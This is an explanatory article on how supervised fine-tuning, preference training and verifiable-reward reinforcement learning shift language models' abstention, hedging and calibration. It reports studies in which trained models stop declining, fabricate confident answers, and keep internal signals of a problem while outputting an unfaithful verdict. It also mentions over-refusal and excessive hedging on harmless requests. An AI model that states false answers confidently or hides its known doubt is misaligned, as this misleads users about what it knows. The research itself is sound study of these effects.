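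Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. When the correct options for unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When those correct options were half B and half C, the predictions moved towards that split. In both cases the model still favoured the correct option on familiar questions.

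For TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by counting how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data:

| Labels in the training data | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More abstentions |
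| The same number of "I don't know" labels, but unrelated to familiarity | No change in how often the model abstained |

This is good evidence for Schulman's claim that imitating unknown answers teaches a model to make things up, because only the labels differed. Imitation can also teach a model when to abstain if the labels follow what the base model knows, which qualifies the view that it can't. Labels unrelated to what the model knows have the same fault as admissions of ignorance in pretraining text, which reflect what the writer didn't know.

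Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. When the model lost 3 points for either abstaining or answering wrongly, it guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When it lost no points for abstaining, it abstained more often instead.

### Relabelling questions by what the model knows

These results suggest a remedy, which takes four steps:

1. Ask the base model each training question many times.
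2. Compare its answers with the reference answer, and mark the question as unknown if none of them is right.
3. Replace the reference answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", and keep the other reference answers.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the new labels with the usual loss.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Their figures imply the following percentages of all test questions:

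| Labels for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, relabelling reduced wrong answers by about 35 per hundred questions and correct answers by about 7. The relabelled model would therefore rank lower under right-or-wrong marking, but higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.2 points. Much of the drop in accuracy presumably came from declining questions the model could have answered correctly, since it declined so many.

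The rule for marking questions as unknown also affects how cautious the model becomes. Under the rule above, a question the model gets right in 10% of samples counts as known, so the model is trained to answer it despite a 90% chance of error. If researchers instead marked a question as unknown whenever the model got it right in less than half of samples, training would aim to make the model answer only when its chance of being correct was at least about 50%. An error penalty of one point would set the same threshold. Changing the threshold later requires relabelling the data and training again.

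*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier form of the method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted. In the main version, the researchers asked the model each question once, kept the true answer as the label, and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model therefore learned to hedge its answer instead of withholding it. One variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Another drew ten answers to each question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most, so the researchers did not need reference answers to identify them.

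This training could work better than sampling several answers at test time. Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and used average precision, where 100 is perfect, to measure how well the ranking put correct answers above wrong ones. LLaMA-13B scored 95.4 with the variant based on disagreement, on questions from the factual dataset ParaRel about subjects in its training data. It scored 89.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, with ten answers sampled for each test question.

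The skill transferred unevenly to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues compared the main version of R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models and two datasets. R-Tuning had higher average precision in four of the six cases. On new subjects in ParaRel, it raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6. Training on five datasets together gave better results, including on a dataset outside the five. This partly supports the researchers' description of refusal as a "meta-skill".

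The R-Tuning paper also tested models on three sets of questions that have no valid answer, for example because they contradict common sense. Models trained with R-Tuning declined 87–99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1–35%. However, a model that declined every question would score 100% on such a test.

R-Tuning offers only two levels of confidence, whereas other supervised methods train models to state a probability. Its labels also reflect the base model's abilities, which can change during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers that the model currently gives. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to encourage truthfulness.

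The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined training to refuse harmful requests with CRaFT, a newer method for teaching models to decline questions they can't answer. When safety training came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Applying CRaFT first avoided both losses.

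### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

A long reference answer may contain both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, so replacing all of it with "I don't know" would discard useful material. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore checked each claim separately. A separate model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it. They then removed the unknown claims from the reference answer, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

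Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 ordinary prompts and kept about 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from their other figures:

| Model | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approximate) | Share supported |
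|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned without claims to which the base model gave low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuned only on claims the base model could recall | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own finished version | 243 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 60.5% |

Keeping only claims the base model could recall removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also halved the supported ones. Almost all of the model's refusals were about people the ordinary fine-tuned model had hallucinated about. On a second test with a wider range of topics, the model also declined to answer about some well-known ones. Filtering by probability removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, but it did not teach the model to decline.

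Alibaba's finished version declined nearly as many biographies as the most cautious of these models but gave more than twice as many supported claims. It went through much more extensive training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one method, but it shows that a model of this size can decline often without losing so much correct information.

### Declining by default

Research into the internal activity of a finished model also links abstention to familiarity. In 2025 Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the model declines to answer by default. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the mechanism: features (patterns of internal activity associated with concepts) that represent known people and things suppress the default refusal. A name such as Michael Jordan activates these features and lets the model answer, while an unfamiliar name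 leaves the refusal in place.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's paper on this work, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants, and the model then makes something up.

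Kang and colleagues found that a model has a default response to unfamiliar questions, and that training can turn this response into an abstention. The pathway is consistent with that finding, but it does not show that supervised fine-tuning created the default in Claude. Anthropic studied a finished model, and finding the source would require comparing copies of it from before and after each stage of training. Claude could have learned to recognize names in pretraining and to decline in a later stage. Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so at least the recognition is not unique to Claude.

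A model's familiarity with a subject may also partly explain why refusal training transfers unevenly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject (knowledge-based) from those that don't (unconnected). After training on unconnected hallucinations, a LLaMA model refused 82% of new cases of that kind. Training on knowledge-based hallucinations generalised poorly to new knowledge-based cases, and the model refused only 23.5% of unconnected ones. The internal activity behind knowledge-based hallucinations was too varied for the model to learn a consistent pattern. Refusal training may therefore work better for a question about an unknown actor than for one about an obscure detail of a famous actor's life.

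## Human preferences and reward models that favour confident answers

Preference training doesn't need a reference answer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, and its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score.
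3. The language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training strengthens whatever scored well.

If R(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the reward model's loss on a pair is

−ln σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 predicts that raters will split evenly, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will pick the higher-scoring response. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

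This loss does not measure whether a response is true. An error lowers the score only if raters notice it, or if it resembles errors they have noticed.

### Errors that raters miss

Suppose raters value a correct answer at 1 point, an abstention at 0 and an error at −L, but they catch only a share c of the errors and take the rest for correct answers. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being correct is then

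p + (1 − p)(1 − c) − (1 − p)cL.

A model earns more reward on average by answering than by abstaining when p is above 1 − 1/(c(1 + L)), where p is the probability that its answer is correct, c is the share of errors raters catch, and L is the penalty for a caught error relative to the reward for a correct answer. If raters catch every error, this threshold is L/(1 + L). With L = 3, it is 75% when raters catch every error and 50% when they catch half. When they catch a quarter or less, the model never does better by abstaining. Raters who strongly dislike errors can therefore still train a model to guess, especially about obscure facts.

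A rater who can't check a claim has to judge it by how it sounds. A reward model trained on such ratings may then score answers the same way on prompts that no rater has seen, including ones where a rater would have spotted a mistake.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If raters pick plain wording over hedged wording 55% of the time, the gap in reward is about 0.2. With β = 0.1, a model that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge about 12% of them.

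### How people judge hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident answers in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Raters had a small bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. They did not favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", which were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

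Plain statements may do well because readers already take them as confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

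Marking down a hedged answer is sometimes reasonable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which studied how models answer when nobody asks about their confidence, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater choosing between two answers they can't check would therefore often do well to pick the unhedged one. This may explain part of the bias in the four datasets, where the chosen and rejected texts differed in more than their hedges. But 75.3% of the wrong answers in the study had no hedge, so a rater who relied on hedges to spot errors would miss most of them.

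Misplaced hedges can also make people doubt correct statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner whose statements were sometimes wrong. Hedging exactly the wrong statements reduced acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of correct ones. When the hedges instead followed an estimate of the system's uncertainty, some were attached to correct statements, and people rated those statements as less likely to be correct. A model that is learning to hedge will make the same mistake, and raters may give it lower scores as a result.

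### Reward models and confident wording

Zhou and colleagues tested how a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scores wording alone. They gave it questions about capital cities and responses that consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the responses could not differ in correctness. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Taken literally, the gap between plain and uncertain openings predicts that more than 99% of raters would pick the plain one, a far stronger bias than the datasets contain. However, sentence fragments are unusual inputs for a reward model, so the exact scores may not mean much.

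*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on responses from RewardBench, a standard test set of chosen and rejected responses. The researchers added a random confidence score to each response, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), and compared versions that differed only in this score. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when raters had rejected the response. When the chosen response had a low confidence score and the rejected one had a high score, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before. This shows that the models favour high confidence regardless of a response's overall quality, but it doesn't isolate correctness, because raters can reject a correct response for its tone or length.

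Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions from four benchmarks. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy here is how often the correct answer scored higher than a plain wrong one:

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | How often a hedged wrong answer outscored a plain wrong one on MMLU (%) |
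|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 37.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 28.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2.9 |

DeBERTa, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested, had the smallest drop, but its accuracy started at only about 50%, which is chance. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, yet on MMLU it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in more than half of the pairs. A language model trained on these scores would usually earn a higher reward by dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer was right.

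The bias varied with the subject. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues also labelled correct answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. For the best of the five models, the label with the highest reward correlated at 0.35 with whether the model had identified the correct answer. Some reward models therefore use confidence labels as they should, but only weakly.

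### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known evidence of an effect on a finished model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probability that GPT-4 gave to each lettered option on part of MMLU against how often that option was correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training (all the training after pretraining). Both versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so the model had not lost knowledge.

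A bias against hedges can't easily explain this result, because a single-letter answer has no wording to hedge. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer rather than match how often each answer is right. Suppose a model's best option is correct 70% of the time and its second option is correct the other 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. But if each correct answer scores one point, a model that picks options with those probabilities averages 0.58 points, while one that always picks the best option averages 0.70. Maximising reward therefore pushes the best option's probability towards 100%, even with perfect raters.

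OpenAI's comparison doesn't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, but work by Nakkiran and colleagues points more directly to preference training. They compared successive versions of one Mistral 7B model. The version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

Newer models show the same pattern, although the evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and finished versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved by almost five points. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. The chat format accounted for about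 a sixth of the average increase. The confidence that finished models stated in an answer was also 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as their own than when the user supplied it.

Preference training can also make a model more truthful. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was much better. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether the test questions appeared in the post-training data. Raters can often recognize a popular myth, so they probably catch more of these errors than errors about a stranger's birthday. OpenAI also reports that RLHF can leave models "excessively hedging" on harmless requests, so the training doesn't always reduce hedging. The effect of RLHF depends partly on the instructions raters receive.

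### Asking for a probability

A model with poorly calibrated answer probabilities can still retain some information about its uncertainty. Tian and colleagues asked five chat models to give a probability with each answer. They compared this stated confidence with the model's answer probability, which they estimated from how often ten samples agreed. For GPT-4, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all three tests: 0.024 versus 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 versus 0.219 on the science questions of SciQ, and 0.350 versus 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1 was an exception on two of the tests. On SciQ, for example, its ECE rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it stated a probability for a single guess.

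Leng and colleagues found that RLHF makes stated confidence too high. They compared models before and after RLHF or DPO on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models stated a wide range of confidence before this training and mostly high confidence afterwards. Tian and colleagues instead compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in models that had already been through preference training. The two results are compatible because stated confidence can get worse during training and still be a better measure than the answer probabilities.

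Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the percentages models stated were less well calibrated than their answer probabilities. But they asked for a percentage on each of the four options in turn, three of which were wrong, so the models had to rate many answers they would not have given. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model rated most likely.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the bias towards high stated confidence. The first retrains an existing reward model on chosen and rejected responses with random high and low confidence scores attached. For each pair, the new loss is

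−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

The first term rewards high confidence in a chosen response, and the second rewards low confidence in a rejected one. No one has to label the responses as true or false.

The second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and then calculates

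r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of past rewards, and w is set to 2. When Δ is 1, a response with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A response with a reward of 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward when the response is better than average and lowers it when the response is worse.

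The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The following ECE values are for the Llama model when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
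| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both methods had a lower ECE than ordinary RLHF on every test, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 points. Surprisingly, ordinary RLHF also lowered ECE on four of the six tests, probably because accuracy improved and not because the model stated lower confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum rose on all six tests.

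The remedies mostly lowered confidence for correct and wrong answers alike. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 for both methods, so stated confidence was little better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the model trained with the adjusted reward got about 10% of the problems right while stating roughly 90% confidence.

The formula for the adjusted reward partly explains this. The adjustment is linear in s, so the best confidence to state is 100% when the model expects an above-average reward and 0% otherwise. This means the adjustment is not a proper scoring rule, and it gives a model that is 70% sure no incentive to say 70%. Both methods also rely on the reward model or the raters to judge quality, so a well-written wrong answer can still earn a bonus for high confidence. They apply only to confidence scores that the prompt requests, not to hedges in ordinary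 answers.

Applying the first method's loss to DPO gave better results. In Mistral 7B, it lowered ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.104 when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, AUROC rose on all six tests, and on GSM8K it rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Part of that gain came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data raised AUROC to 0.60.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedged wording without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that best separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. With this correction, hedging the correct answers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still usually scored plain wording higher when they had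 identified the correct answer, but did so less often when they had not. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

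## Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check rather than the opinions that preference training relies on. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run a program on test cases. Developers use RLVR mainly to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so this is the training stage closest to right-or-wrong marking.

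### How a group of responses changes the model

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which takes four steps for each question:

1. The model writes a group of responses, for example eight.
2. A program gives each response a reward, r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the response's advantage, A = (r − m)/σ.
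4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Suppose one of the eight responses is correct, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct response has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the other seven has −0.38, so training pushes the abstentions down exactly as far as the wrong answers. If none of the eight is correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and nothing changes. The advantages depend only on the number of correct responses:

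| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong answer or an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An abstention never has a positive advantage, so this reward can push it down but never up. (Abstentions could still become more common indirectly, if training made wrong answers less likely and some of the freed probability went to "I don't know".)

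The push against abstaining is strongest on questions the model usually gets right, where it shouldn't abstain anyway, but an update on one question also changes how the model responds to others. In the example above, the five attempts have a combined advantage of 1.13 and the three abstentions −1.13, so the model learns to attempt questions. Questions the model has no chance of getting right don't counteract this, because they don't push it toward either attempting or abstaining.

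Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a general rule for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response always earns b and an attempt earns r with probability p, training on a group that contains both favours the attempt when pr is greater than b. Under a binary reward, abstaining earns 0, so the rule again favours any attempt that could be right. They also trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a statement followed from given rules, and found that updates on puzzles where "yes" was right moved its verdict on "no" puzzles about as much as updates on the "no" puzzles did.

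Facts the model doesn't know at all add little to this pressure to answer. If the model guesses a stranger's birthday in all eight responses, the chance that at least one is right is about 2.2%, so nearly all such groups of responses leave the model unchanged. Most of the pressure must come from questions the model can sometimes get right.

### Fewer abstentions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or less.

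In one example, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The problem doesn't say where the set starts, so the erased number could be many different values. The trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean, so the loss of abstentions doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

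Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions largely reversed the effect. The reward was still binary, but only a refusal earned it on the unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the UMWP problems, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training.

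This remedy teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, which is different from recognising gaps in its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in the SelfAware dataset. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also refuse factual questions it could answer.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions that call for abstention in *AbstentionBench*. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. They counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, so their results also cover some hedging. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the non-reasoning models they came from.

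That figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. A better test comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after RLVR, which trained the models on mathematics and checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version.

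Training a model to imitate a reasoning model can also remove most of its abstentions. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared three models of the same size on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek-R1 model, declined 76. Skywork-OR1-32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after further reinforcement learning, declined 63.

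Almost all of this drop came before the further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill imitated reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up that model's tendency not to abstain. It also started from Qwen's base model, not the Instruct version, so it may never have learned to decline to answer as the Instruct version does.

Once a model has stopped abstaining, it can be hard to train it to abstain again, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes gives. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, encountered this problem on open mathematics questions. They scored abstentions above wrong answers, but their model almost never abstained before training, and afterwards it didn't abstain at all.

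### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A model that has stopped abstaining may still detect a problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in models' chains of reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

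Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in models that had learned to claim that a statement followed from the rules when it did not. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The same classifier still ranked the puzzles well in ten models that had stopped giving the honest verdict, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. These runs rewarded one verdict without checking whether it was correct, so they are an analogy for binary rewards, not a direct test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that, in arithmetic, RLVR changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

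### Wrong answers can rise or fall

When a model stops abstaining, the number of wrong answers doesn't have to rise, because training can also make the model more accurate. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models with GRPO and a binary reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. These are percentages of all test questions:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
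|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, but told to abstain when unsure | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning on true answers | 30.1 | 69.9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, but told to abstain when unsure | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning on true answers | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |

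The binary reward eliminated abstentions in both models, but wrong answers rose by 18.5 points in Qwen and fell by 11.6 in Llama. Wrong answers also rose in Qwen and fell in Llama on three other sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on. Qwen had been declining to answer a third of the questions, so it had many more abstentions that could become wrong answers. Llama had rarely abstained, and its accuracy rose much more than Qwen's.

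The trained Qwen model scores higher than the original if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.76 points, and lower if it loses more. The trained Llama model scores higher than the original at any penalty. Supervised fine-tuning also eliminated abstentions, and left both models with more errors than the binary reward did.

The tradeoff was much worse on the factual questions in the study by Zeng and colleagues. R1-Distill got only 3.7% right of the questions that it answered but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had declined. This added more than 2,000 wrong answers and fewer than 100 correct ones. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% right on the questions that its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had declined.

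### Higher confidence

Training with a binary reward can change how confident a model sounds, even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and state 90% confidence, while the other four are wrong and state 60%. Each correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1, so training makes the model more likely to state 90% confidence. It may then do so on questions it gets wrong, too.

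Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a general version of this effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If a model is overconfident, and more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, a training step that improves accuracy also raises confidence, which by itself makes calibration worse. The calculation leaves out the step's gain in accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the gap between confidence and accuracy must grow.

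In their experiment, however, the gap grew. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO, with its extended reasoning mode off, and tested it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which is ECE restricted to groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although the model also became more accurate. The test has only 30 problems, and the experiment's description doesn't specify whether the model stated its confidence or the researchers calculated it from token probabilities. In later work, *RL-ARC* (2026) similarly reports that standard reasoning training often leads to high confidence in wrong answers, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that RLVR by itself doesn't aim at calibration.

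GRPO can also cause overconfidence because it divides by the standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events. The model outputs a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Like the pretraining loss, this reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and in a group of eight responses four say 70% and four say 90%. The 90% forecasts score slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. On average, a 90% forecast scores 0.08 below the group mean, so training on the difference from the mean would favour 70%. But dividing that difference by the standard deviation turns the small gain into an advantage of exactly 1 and the large loss into exactly −1. A 90% forecast then gets 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, which averages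 0.4, so training favours it. By the same calculation, training would favour 99% over 90%.

In the simplest experiment, with 20 categories of simulated events, GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest or highest probability allowed, 1% or 99%. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Next, Qwen3-4B was trained on real experimental data to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was about the same. PPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

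These results come from training with a proper scoring rule, so they do not show that binary rewards cause overconfidence. Under a binary reward, the division rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so abstentions and wrong answers still score the same. The bias also depends on all the responses in a group being scored against the same chance outcome. When a model answers factual questions, some responses in a group can be right and others wrong, so the effect may be different. The finding matters more for training that scores stated confidence, because GRPO can undo the honesty that a proper scoring rule is meant to encourage.

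### Why reasoning models can look better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and asked each model to choose one of ten levels of confidence. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, though the two models were almost equally accurate.

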